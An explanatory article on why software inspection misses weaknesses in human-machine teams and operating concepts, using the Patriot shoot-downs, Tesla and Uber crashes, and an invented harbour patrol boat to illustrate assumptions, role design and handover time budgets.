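# Finding weaknesses in human-machine teams and operating concepts that software inspection misses

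## What software inspection covers and what it leaves out

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task people delegate to it without continuous human control, such as a driver-assistance system, a warehouse robot or an unmanned patrol boat. Few of them work alone, because people set the task, watch a display, answer requests and take over when something fails. Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about such a system under stated conditions and judging the system against stated criteria. Much of that evidence usually comes from the software, which is available early and which a computer can check easily and repeatedly. However, some failures occur while the software does exactly what its designers intended. For example, a driver may stop watching the road when the designers expected the driver to keep watching it.

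### Basic terms

A *concept of operations* is a written account of who will use a system, for what purpose, where, under which rules and procedures, and on which assumptions. A *human-machine team* is the people and machines that share a task, together with the roles, displays and procedures that connect them. *Software inspection* here means examining code, models, requirements and their automated tests without having real users work with the system. Programmers often use the phrase to mean only reading code.

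Tests of the whole machine fall into two phases. Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system, and operational testing has typical users work with it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for testers of US military systems, describes live developmental testing on a closed track, where the test team plans and controls what the machine encounters. Operational testing takes place in war games or exercises, with human operators following the concept of operations. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, point out that developmental testing has traditionally relied on physical measurements such as speed or response time, whereas operational testing ends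 in a judgement about whether the system is effective and suitable.

Writers on autonomy also classify systems by the person's role. A person *in the loop* must approve or reject what the machine recommends. A person *on the loop* supervises and steps in only when something looks wrong, as when someone monitors a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down. With the person *out of the loop*, the system runs without human input or oversight. A system may move between all three during a mission, so the Department of Defense wants testers to examine the transitions and the cases where an expected intervention never comes. These labels describe the role the person is intended to play. In missile defence, the Department warns, the time to respond may be so short that the operator cannot act effectively, blindly trusts the machine, or refuses to trust it at all.

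Two concepts from psychology explain much of what goes wrong. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who only watch a machine tend to lose it. According to Sparrow and colleagues, they no longer know what the machine is doing or why, they notice faults too late, and they are too slow or too out of practice to take over. *Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, is accepting a machine's wrong output when the person could have known it was wrong. New users check a machine against other sources, then check less as their trust rises. Sustained good performance helps build that trust, so a more reliable program may leave its user less ready for the rare error.

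### What each kind of inspection establishes

In a code review, programmers read the source code and look for mistakes and departures from the design. A good review shows that the code does what competent readers take the requirements to mean. In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it and finds defects such as buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) or deadlocks (two processes each waiting forever for the other).

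Formal verification goes further by producing proofs. In model checking, engineers build a finite model of the system, and a tool searches the model's states for any that violate a stated property. In theorem proving, they prove mathematically that the design meets its specification. These results are stronger evidence about the model than any number of tests. The Department of Defense recommends these methods, especially for safety-critical functions, but cautions that they can become very expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. It treats a proof as one part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

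Components that learn from data need a different check, because their behaviour depends on the training examples as well as on the code. Developers score the model on examples that they kept out of training. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. These scores depend on the test set as well as the model. Suppose a baggage scanner flags 90% of bags that hold a weapon and 2% of bags that do not. If half the bags in the test set hold weapons, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or about 98%. If one bag in a thousand does, precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4%. With the same model, the guard beside the scanner now sees about 22 false alarms for every real one, and will probably come to treat alarms differently.

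### Why correct software is not enough

The argument for looking beyond inspection has four steps.

1. Inspection examines what software does with its inputs, and compares this with a specification.
2. Whether the resulting behaviour causes harm depends also on who receives the output, what else that person has to do, which rules apply and where the system operates.
3. Those facts belong to the concept of operations and to the setting. They can change while every line of code stays the same.
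4. Identical code can therefore be safe under one concept of operations and dangerous under another, and an examination of the code alone cannot tell the two apart.

In an invented example, an unmanned boat guards a restricted area of a harbour. When a vessel comes near, the software sends a picture to an operator, who has 30 seconds to clear the vessel to pass. If the operator doesn't answer in time, the boat moves across the vessel's path. Checking a picture takes 20 seconds. Under one concept of operations, the operator supervises one boat in a quiet harbour and receives four alerts an hour. Under another, the operator supervises six boats in a busy port and receives 120 alerts an hour.

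An alert gets its full check in time only if it waits no more than 10 seconds for the operator's attention. If alerts arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the operator takes them in order and spends 20 seconds on each, then by queueing theory the chance of a timely check is (1 − 20λ) × e^(10λ). With four alerts an hour, this is about 99%. With 120 an hour, it is about 47%, although the operator is busy only two thirds of the time. The software works perfectly in both places, but in the busy port more than half of the vessels that set off an alert meet a blocking boat before anybody has finished looking at the picture.

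Sparrow and colleagues describe the same pattern in two 2018 reports of Tesla cars that ran into stationary fire trucks with the driver-assistance system switched on. Radar in a moving car gives many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore such echoes and left the driver to watch for stationary obstacles. Sparrow and colleagues write that the cars "likely behaved as intended", but they wrote before the official investigations had ended and offered this as a possible explanation, not a finding. They argue that better perception would not be enough, and that the designers would also have to change the concept of operations so that the driver's part is one that people can perform reliably.

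A simulation study by Chen and Barnes, summarised by Sparrow and colleagues, also offers some support. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a planning program, and the experimenters varied how much reasoning the program gave for each route change it recommended. People and program together did best when the message included the reason for the change. They did less well when it gave no reason, and also when it gave both the reason and the time at which the information had arrived. Checking the longest message for accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

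### Where such weaknesses sit

The trouble in the harbour example starts with the assumption that alerts will be rare enough for one person to handle. Such assumptions often go unwritten because, according to the Department of Defense, people have traditionally written concepts of operations for human readers, who could infer what the text left out. Designers cannot count on a machine to do the same. Assumptions can also become false when a system is used somewhere new. One of the Department's examples is a ground vehicle built for well-marked American roads that a later mission sends to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left.

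Weaknesses can also lie in the roles people are given. The harbour operator has to judge each vessel, which nobody could do at the second port's rate. A role can also demand too little. Sparrow and colleagues observe of the Tesla cases that people are not good at staying alert for long periods with no actual duties. Failures of this sort come from how work is allocated, and it makes little sense to classify them as software defects or driver carelessness.

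Even sensible roles need procedures to connect them, such as rules for who speaks first, what silence means, and how control passes from one party to the other. The rule that the boat may block a vessel if the operator says nothing does no harm until the operator falls behind. A team can also fail when person and machine both act reasonably. Sparrow and colleagues describe a team that has several workable courses of action, but the machine pursues one while the person pursues another.

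An adversary can exploit this without altering the code. One who learns the 30-second rule could send a dozen cheap dinghies towards the restricted area, fill the operator's queue and cause the patrol boats to obstruct a ferry. Security reviewers ordinarily look for ways to break into the software or deceive its sensors, but in this attack every sensor reading is true. The Department of Defense adds that autonomous systems often operate with little human oversight, so the "sanity check" an operator used to provide may be missing when false information arrives.

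### Code coverage and test coverage

*Code coverage* and *test coverage* are easily confused. Code coverage is how much of a program's source code runs during a series of tests. Test coverage, as the Department of Defense uses the term, is how thoroughly the tests sample the range of conditions, and combinations of conditions, in which the system has to work. The Department calls code coverage an important metric for software components, but says it does not necessarily indicate whether testing of the whole system is adequate.

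The patrol boat's waiting routine has two branches, one for an answer and one for silence. Two automated tests run every line, giving 100% code coverage, but neither includes a second alert. The gap between code coverage and the situations tested is even wider for neural networks, because the program performs much the same calculation on every picture and a single picture may run nearly all the code.

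Tests, on the other hand, cannot practically cover every combination of conditions. The Department lists factors of weather, terrain, background traffic, threats and teammates, and estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. Ten factors with eight settings each already give 8^10, or about 1.07 billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. Random sampling does not solve the problem either. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, so testers cannot tell how often each combination will occur in service, and that the number of possible states grows even faster when people and machines share the work. Testers therefore have to choose which conditions matter, and they must start from the concept of operations.

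### Could better requirements or models bring these flaws within reach?

An engineer may object, with good reason, that the patrol boat merely lacked a requirement. On this view, inspection would have caught the flaw if somebody had written "the operator shall have time to check every alert" and the formal model had included the operator.

Requirements for teamwork can be written. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that current requirements concentrate on technical correctness and do not adequately capture teamwork. They collected 361 teamwork requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers and sorted them into six groups: information, control, communication, safety, performance monitoring and authority. A designer who reads through such a list will notice omissions.

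Translating requirements into formal notation exposes more weaknesses. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress and translated them into 117 distinct formal statements. They used FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into logic. The translation revealed missing assumptions about the robot's starting state, and a contradiction. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk, but two others required it to use several channels of communication before confirming if speech was incomplete or the room was too noisy. The researchers found these flaws in the design of the human-robot team without testing the robot on people.

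The same study also shows the method's limits. One requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", which the formal version defines as within 30 seconds. That figure came from an expert's experience of laboratory experiments, and Chakraborty and colleagues stress that the tool cannot determine the right figure. Two other requirements, that the robot listen for speech during its own announcements and that it stop an announcement when the user speaks, became the same formula, which omits the duty to listen. A requirement that the robot warn its user also doesn't ensure that the user understands the warning.

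Models that include the user have had successes but present a similar difficulty. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports formal analyses of mode confusion, where a pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. It also describes a logical model of the Air France flight 447 crash that reproduced the investigators' conclusion that the pilots had stopped believing their displays. However, reproducing a known accident is easier than predicting one. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) gives an example closer to prediction, in which researchers extracted patterns of insulin-pump use from clinical data and calculated how each pattern would affect a patient's glucose.

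Limited knowledge of people holds the method back. Engineers can model a machine because they designed it, but workload, trust and situation awareness are hard to define precisely and to measure directly, as Wang and Pinto note. Of the twelve entries in their comparison of formal models, only one could handle probabilities. Two years later, *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) still described work on combining formal methods with models of human thinking as being at an early stage. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the Naval Postgraduate School, states more bluntly that no current method links the properties people want of a whole system to software requirements that engineers could verify, particularly for human-machine teams. That claim seems too broad given the dressing-robot study, but it fairly describes how much of the work is still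 done by hand.

A proof about a human-robot team can depend on what it assumes about the person. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that hands an object to a person and releases it only if the person's gaze, grip and hand position are right. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. Because they wanted to study the robot's reliability in typical use, they set the probability that the person becomes bored or distracted to zero. This choice is legitimate and they state it openly, but the result depends heavily on it. If people abandon more than 5% of handovers, the requirement fails however good the robot is. Webster and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that a model of this type will ever capture human behaviour in full, but they still consider it necessary to model the person.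 They compare proof, simulation and physical experiment, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a model, a requirement or a tool may be wrong.

Inspection can find contradictions and omissions in written assumptions and show what follows from them, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true. Cheaper or faster proofs would not change this, because someone still has to measure, with people at work, how quickly they lose interest in a handover or how long an operator needs for a picture.

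## Writing down the concept of operations and its assumptions

Testers can check an assumption about people or places only if somebody has written it down, and it belongs in the concept of operations. However, the Department of Defense complains that concepts and requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable, and it considers good testing nearly impossible when they are. These documents are also worth writing early. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites research on aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety were made during concept development.

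### What a testable concept contains

A statement is testable if two people who watch the same trial would agree on whether it held. It usually needs a condition, an action and a limit, as in "At up to 31 alerts an hour, an operator who has passed the course checks at least 90% of pictures before the 30 seconds run out." The statement "The operator supervises the boat" has an action but no condition or limit.

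For the harbour patrol boat described earlier, the concept would have to cover at least the following:

- The mission, including what counts as failure. The boat keeps vessels without a permit out of the restricted area, and it fails if it blocks a vessel that has one.
- Operating conditions, such as which harbour, what wave height, day or night, and how much traffic.
- The users and their training. The concept says who sits at the screen, how many boats that person supervises, how long a shift lasts and which course the person must have passed.
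- Authority to act. The boat may cross a vessel's path on its own, but only the operator may clear a vessel to pass, and only the harbour master may suspend the blocking rule.
- Information flows, meaning what each party sees, how old the information may be and who has to pass it on.
- Rules of the road, or rules of engagement if the system carries weapons. The boat must obey the collision regulations, and the concept has to say which rule wins when guarding the area conflicts with giving way.
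- Fallback procedures for a lost link, a failed sensor or a silent operator. Each one needs a trigger that somebody can detect, a person or machine to carry it out, and a time limit.

The writers then have to look for gaps and contradictions. The Department of Defense notes that an action that is right in one situation is often wrong in another, so the text must give the available actions and say when each is correct. For example, blocking a vessel is right if it is an intruder but wrong if it is a burning yacht heading for the nearest quay. The concept is incomplete if it never mentions emergencies. It is inconsistent if it says that no vessel may enter without clearance and also that vessels in distress have priority, without saying which rule prevails.

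### Listing the assumptions

An assumption is something that must be true for the concept to work but that the system cannot make true by itself. Writers can find many assumptions by asking what would make each statement in the concept fail. Some assumptions involve numbers, which are worth calculating before choosing a test. By the queueing formula given earlier, an operator who takes 20 seconds per picture checks 90% of alerts in time if no more than 31 arrive per hour. At 31 alerts per hour, an operator who takes 25 seconds checks only about 82% in time. The alert rate and the checking time therefore need separate entries, because an error in either can make the plan fail.

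Each entry should record the evidence so far, the sign that the assumption is failing, and a test that could refute it. These sample entries for the patrol boat are invented.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Sign that it is failing | Test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 31 alerts an hour reach one operator | Four weeks of radar logs, all from autumn | Any hour with more than 25 alerts | Replay the busiest summer weekend; refuted if any hour exceeds 31 |
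| Operators check a picture in 20 seconds on average | Trial with six engineers, in daylight | The average for a shift rises above 20 seconds | Typical operators check night pictures in the last hour of a shift; refuted if they average over 20 seconds |
| The 30 seconds start when the picture appears on the screen | A sentence in the design document | Boat and screen logs differ by more than a second | Run the link at its slowest permitted speed and compare the two clocks |
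| Skippers understand that a boat across their path means "stop" | None | Vessels hold their course after the boat has moved | Skippers who have had no briefing approach the area; refuted if any fails to stop clear of the boat |
| The control room notices a lost link within a minute | An automated test shows only that the boat stops | Someone outside the control room reports an outage first | Cut the link without warning on a night shift; refuted if nobody reacts within 60 seconds |

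"None" is a useful entry in the evidence column because it shows where to test first. The warning sign should appear before the harm, so the threshold in the first row is 25 alerts, not 31. The writers should decide before the test which result would refute the assumption. Otherwise, they may respond to a poor result by moving the limit instead of changing the plan.

An unlisted assumption of this kind contributed to 28 deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error in Patriot's software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had found the error through inspection and written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without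 restarting it. This belief was mistaken, and somebody could have checked it by asking a few crews when they had last restarted the computer.

### Broad and narrow concepts

A narrow concept takes fewer trials to test. Suppose the patrol boat's concept covers 12 harbours, four kinds of light, five sea states and six levels of traffic. That gives 1,440 combinations, or 14,400 trials at ten trials each. Limiting the concept to one harbour, two kinds of light, three sea states and four levels of traffic leaves 24 combinations and 240 trials. But a narrow concept protects people only if somebody notices when the boat has left its limits and there is something safe to do then. A limit on wave height is of little use on a boat that cannot measure waves. Users under pressure may also ignore a limit that keeps them from doing their job, and people tend to use a system more widely after it is fielded.

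The Department of Defense gives an example of how a written description of behaviour can be too detailed or too vague. Systems engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If they don't know much about autonomy and try to specify everything, they may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other. They may also list the objects the arm must not touch, but the list cannot include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or they may remove whatever seems untestable until only a high-level statement is left, and the designer has to guess what they need. The Department adds that restricting the operating environment just to make requirements easier to state may still not produce adequate ones.

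It seems best to state a broad goal but permit operation only under narrow conditions, then widen those conditions as evidence comes in. The Patriot shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in 2003 show the danger of defining a threat too broadly while knowing too little about the surroundings.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and launchers, and a battalion command post directs several batteries. The full Army inquiries are classified, but the public record includes official summaries and the accounts of John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shoot-downs.

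*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile-defence system designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft and missiles share the sky and mistakes are much more likely. In its first guidance for Patriot, the Army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 war, however, crews used it against Scuds, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

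In 2003, the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the largely automatic procedures and training crews to trust the software would have suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

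The two shoot-downs amount to about 0.005% of the 41,000 sorties, although the rate would be higher counting only flights within Patriot's reach. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of their targets. If they had faced 900 enemy missiles, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so one fatal mistake per million observations would have been enough to cause losses on this scale.

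#### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. No reply came, and the crew fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

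The inquiry found many contributing failures. Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The crew had trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

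The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Aircraft without working IFF had a procedure to follow, but the airmen could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The aircraft returned at the published speeds and heights, which planners had set without considering where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

The US investigation found no negligence. The crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That points to a weakness in the rules, which the British inquiry judged too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from such a misclassification. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough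 on their own to cause the loss, though other safeguards might have prevented it. The claim that they were enough fits poorly with the British findings, since an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. In Hawley's account, Patriot then reported a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Because of the precaution, an order to ready the launchers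 could also make them fire, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

In US Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command post, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles launched. The two accounts disagree about whether the radars misread a real aircraft and whether anyone gave an order to fire. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes how two similar radars tracking one object in the same operating mode can produce a false missile target, which would be compatible with Hawley's version.

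Central Command's account also assumes that a second battery's report is independent evidence, and this assumption should be listed. If each battery misreads one track in a thousand and the errors are unrelated, both will misread the same track only once in a million, but if one cause misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence.

#### What the crews had learned to do

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews had little preparation for that minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and judged crews by how well they performed set drills. Crews learned from the Army's culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

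Evidence against that trust already existed. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and procedures did not reflect the finding, and software upgrades did not fully address the problem. Hawley had also warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. In *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Department of Defense, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had identified communications problems in telling friend from foe.

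### What changed afterwards

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the new rule reduced the risk of another such shoot-down but gave up much of the system's purpose. The rule was not tested, because no more Iraqi missiles arrived. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

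Other changes addressed specific findings. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio for battalion command posts, better software for classifying and correlating tracks, and revised procedures. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions.

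Changing how crews learn was harder. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training. Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

Other air-defence crews have had similar problems. During a 2024–25 deployment, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets and hit one, whose crew ejected. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and found that the captain had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it.

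### What software inspection could have caught

The table sorts the main Patriot findings by whether examining the software and requirements, without observing crews at work, could have revealed them. The sorting is a judgement, since none of the inquiries addressed this question.

| Finding | Could software inspection have caught it? | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria also fitted a landing jet | Yes, by running friendly flight paths through the classifier | A list of the missiles Iraq had |
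| Readying a launcher in automatic mode could fire it | Yes, but not the director's misunderstanding | An exercise in which directors give orders in their own words |
| Interference produced false missile tracks | Perhaps, in a simulation with several radars | Several batteries operating close together |
| The cockpit did not show some IFF failures | Perhaps, in a review of the aircraft's design | Cutting the IFF's power on the ground |
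| The battery lacked communications equipment and Mode 1 codes | No | A rehearsal with only the equipment that had arrived |
| The return route took no account of Patriot positions | No | Air and ground planners comparing maps |
| Crews trusted the display and fired early | No | Trials that include false alarms |

Even the first finding depends on the concept of operations. Patriot's criteria covered missiles from around the world, as required, so a reviewer who compared the code with that requirement would have approved it. To see the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know which missiles Iraq had and how many friendly jets would be landing nearby.

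*Machine Failing* objects to separating software too sharply from its users. It argues that the military's usual way of buying software sets operators up to fail by involving them only at the end, when changes to the basic design cost too much. This is a good reason to have operators help write the concept and its list of assumptions before the requirements are final.

Such a list is easy to fill in after an accident, and Hawley accuses the Army's own board of hindsight for recommending a reprimand for the tactical director. He claims only that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error people will make with automation much better than when or how often they will make them. Someone writing the list in 2002 would not have foreseen a Tornado with a dead transponder, but could have included the entry "Patriot can tell aircraft from missiles" and cited the Army's own operational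 test results as evidence against it.

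## Dividing the work between people and machines

Many of the assumptions in a concept of operations concern who does what. The harbour plan, for example, relies on a person to judge pictures and on a boat to steer. Designers can divide such work in two ways, and their choice affects which weaknesses they notice.

### Giving each task to whoever does it better

The older method breaks a job into tasks and assigns each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. For example, the boat watches the water because it can do so all night without tiring, and the operator reviews the pictures because a person is better at telling a lost fishing boat from an intruder. This method takes little effort, produces a clear list of duties, and works well when the tasks hardly affect one another.

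In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) criticise this approach. Who is better at a task can change with the time and the situation. For example, an operator who judges pictures well at noon may judge them badly at four in the morning. Some systems therefore reassign tasks while they run, but it is hard to decide what to change and when, and to predict how a change will affect the rest of the team. The more basic objection is that allocation treats tasks as separate. Johnson and colleagues cite a remark by March, Simon and Guetzkow that the assignment problem, taken literally, eliminates problems of coordination. In the harbour, both tasks are assigned well, but the list of duties doesn't cover what the boat should do while the operator is still looking at the picture.

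### Interdependence analysis

Interdependence analysis, which Johnson and colleagues propose, also starts with a list of tasks, but then examines what the parties need from each other. It looks for three properties. *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. *Predictability* means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. *Directability* means that each party can influence the other's actions through orders, suggestions or warnings.

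Meeting one need often creates another. A blind person needs help finding the way, and a guide dog provides it, but then the person needs to be able to tell the dog where to go. That need didn't exist before the dog arrived, so a list of the person's original tasks would not include it.

The analysis proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Break the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that each step requires.
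2. Choose one party to perform each step and treat the others as possible supporters.
3. Rate the performer as able to do the step alone, able but not fully reliable, able to do only part of it, or unable.
4. Rate what each supporter could add, which may be nothing, greater efficiency, greater reliability, or something the step cannot succeed without.
5. Repeat the ratings with a different performer.
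6. For each relationship worth supporting, write down what the parties must be able to see, predict and direct.

The table applies this to one task of the invented patrol boat, deciding whether an approaching vessel may pass. It shows only one choice of performers.

| Step | Performer | Supporter | See | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the vessel | Boat: able, but unreliable in high waves | Operator: adds reliability by watching the harbour radar | Operator sees which vessels the boat is tracking | Operator knows at what wave height detection gets worse | Operator can mark a vessel the boat has missed |
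| Judge the picture | Operator: able, given 20 seconds | Boat: adds efficiency by putting the nearest vessel first | Operator sees the seconds left; boat receives a signal when the operator opens the picture | Operator knows what the boat will do at zero | Operator can ask for a second picture |
| Block the vessel or let it pass | Boat: can steer, but cannot recognise an emergency | Operator: supplies a judgement the step cannot succeed without | Operator sees the boat's planned course | Operator knows when the boat will start to move | Operator can call off the block at any time |

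The second row suggests an improvement to the 30-second rule. If the boat received a signal when the operator opened a picture, it could wait a little longer for them to finish checking it. This would not help with pictures still in the queue, and it would give a real intruder extra time, so the designers would have to analyse the new arrangement too.

Designers should fill in such a table by interviewing people who do the work. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written at the research organisation MITRE and the Air Force Research Laboratory, recommends 90-minute interviews with at least three to five experienced people for each role. It advises interviewers to ask about particular incidents, because experts tend to describe their work in vague terms.

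The ratings are still judgements, and the table grows quickly with more steps and parties. Johnson and colleagues also warn against sharing too much information, which was the problem with the longest messages in the convoy study described earlier. They illustrate their method with results from a simulated disaster-response contest among 26 teams, but contest results cannot separate the value of a design method from the skill of the team that used it.

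Some weapons engineers see the method as a partial answer to the limits of code review. Miller and Nagy, in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, state that safety rules require code review for critical functions that no person monitors, and that such review is not feasible for machine learning. They would make these functions less autonomous instead. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021), they propose using the analysis to find the critical functions and to define how people and machine should interact. This is sensible if the added person can catch the machine's errors. Otherwise, the function is no less autonomous in practice, and the engineers have replaced code review with a supervisor who cannot help.

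### Four checks on a role

Whichever method the designers use, they should check that each person has four things at the moment of need:

- **Information.** The person can see what the decision depends on, including signs that the machine may be wrong. McDermott and colleagues want the machine to show its sources, its limits and its uncertainty.
- **Authority.** The person may act without first asking someone who could be out of reach, and the controls allow it. McDermott and colleagues argue that people are ultimately accountable for the system's performance, so they must be able to stop, redirect or override the machine.
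- **Skill.** The person has learned the task and practised it recently, including the rare cases in which the machine fails.
- **Time.** The person can notice, understand, decide and act before the harm occurs, with everything else the job demands.

A role fails if any one of these is missing. An excellent operator with full authority cannot help if the warning comes too late, and more training will not fix that. Time is also the easiest of the four to calculate.

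### A time budget for a handover

In a *handover*, control or responsibility passes between a machine and a person. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second raises an alert 60 metres from an obstacle, which leaves 60 / 20 = 3 seconds. The supervisor needs 5 seconds: 1 to look up, 2.5 to understand the scene, 0.5 to choose a response, and 1 to get hands and feet to the controls. The vehicle therefore reaches the obstacle 2 seconds before the supervisor can act. This supervisor can't take over in time even if the code has no errors and raises every alert at 60 metres, as specified.

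The true budget is tighter because the vehicle also needs room to stop. If the person takes t seconds to respond and the vehicle then brakes from speed v at a deceleration of a, the alert must come at least

d = vt + v² / 2a

metres ahead. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, this gives 20 × 5 + 400 / 14, or about 129 metres. If the sensors cannot detect obstacles beyond 60 metres, the designers could lower the speed to about 10 metres a second or let the vehicle brake by itself. They could also require the supervisor to respond within about 1.5 seconds, but this is realistic only for someone who is already watching the road.

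The formula should use the response time of a slow but qualified supervisor. If 5 seconds is only the average, many supervisors will need more time than a 5-second budget allows.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. One operator sat in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency.

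The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
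| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the system off | Starts to steer |

#### Faults in the software

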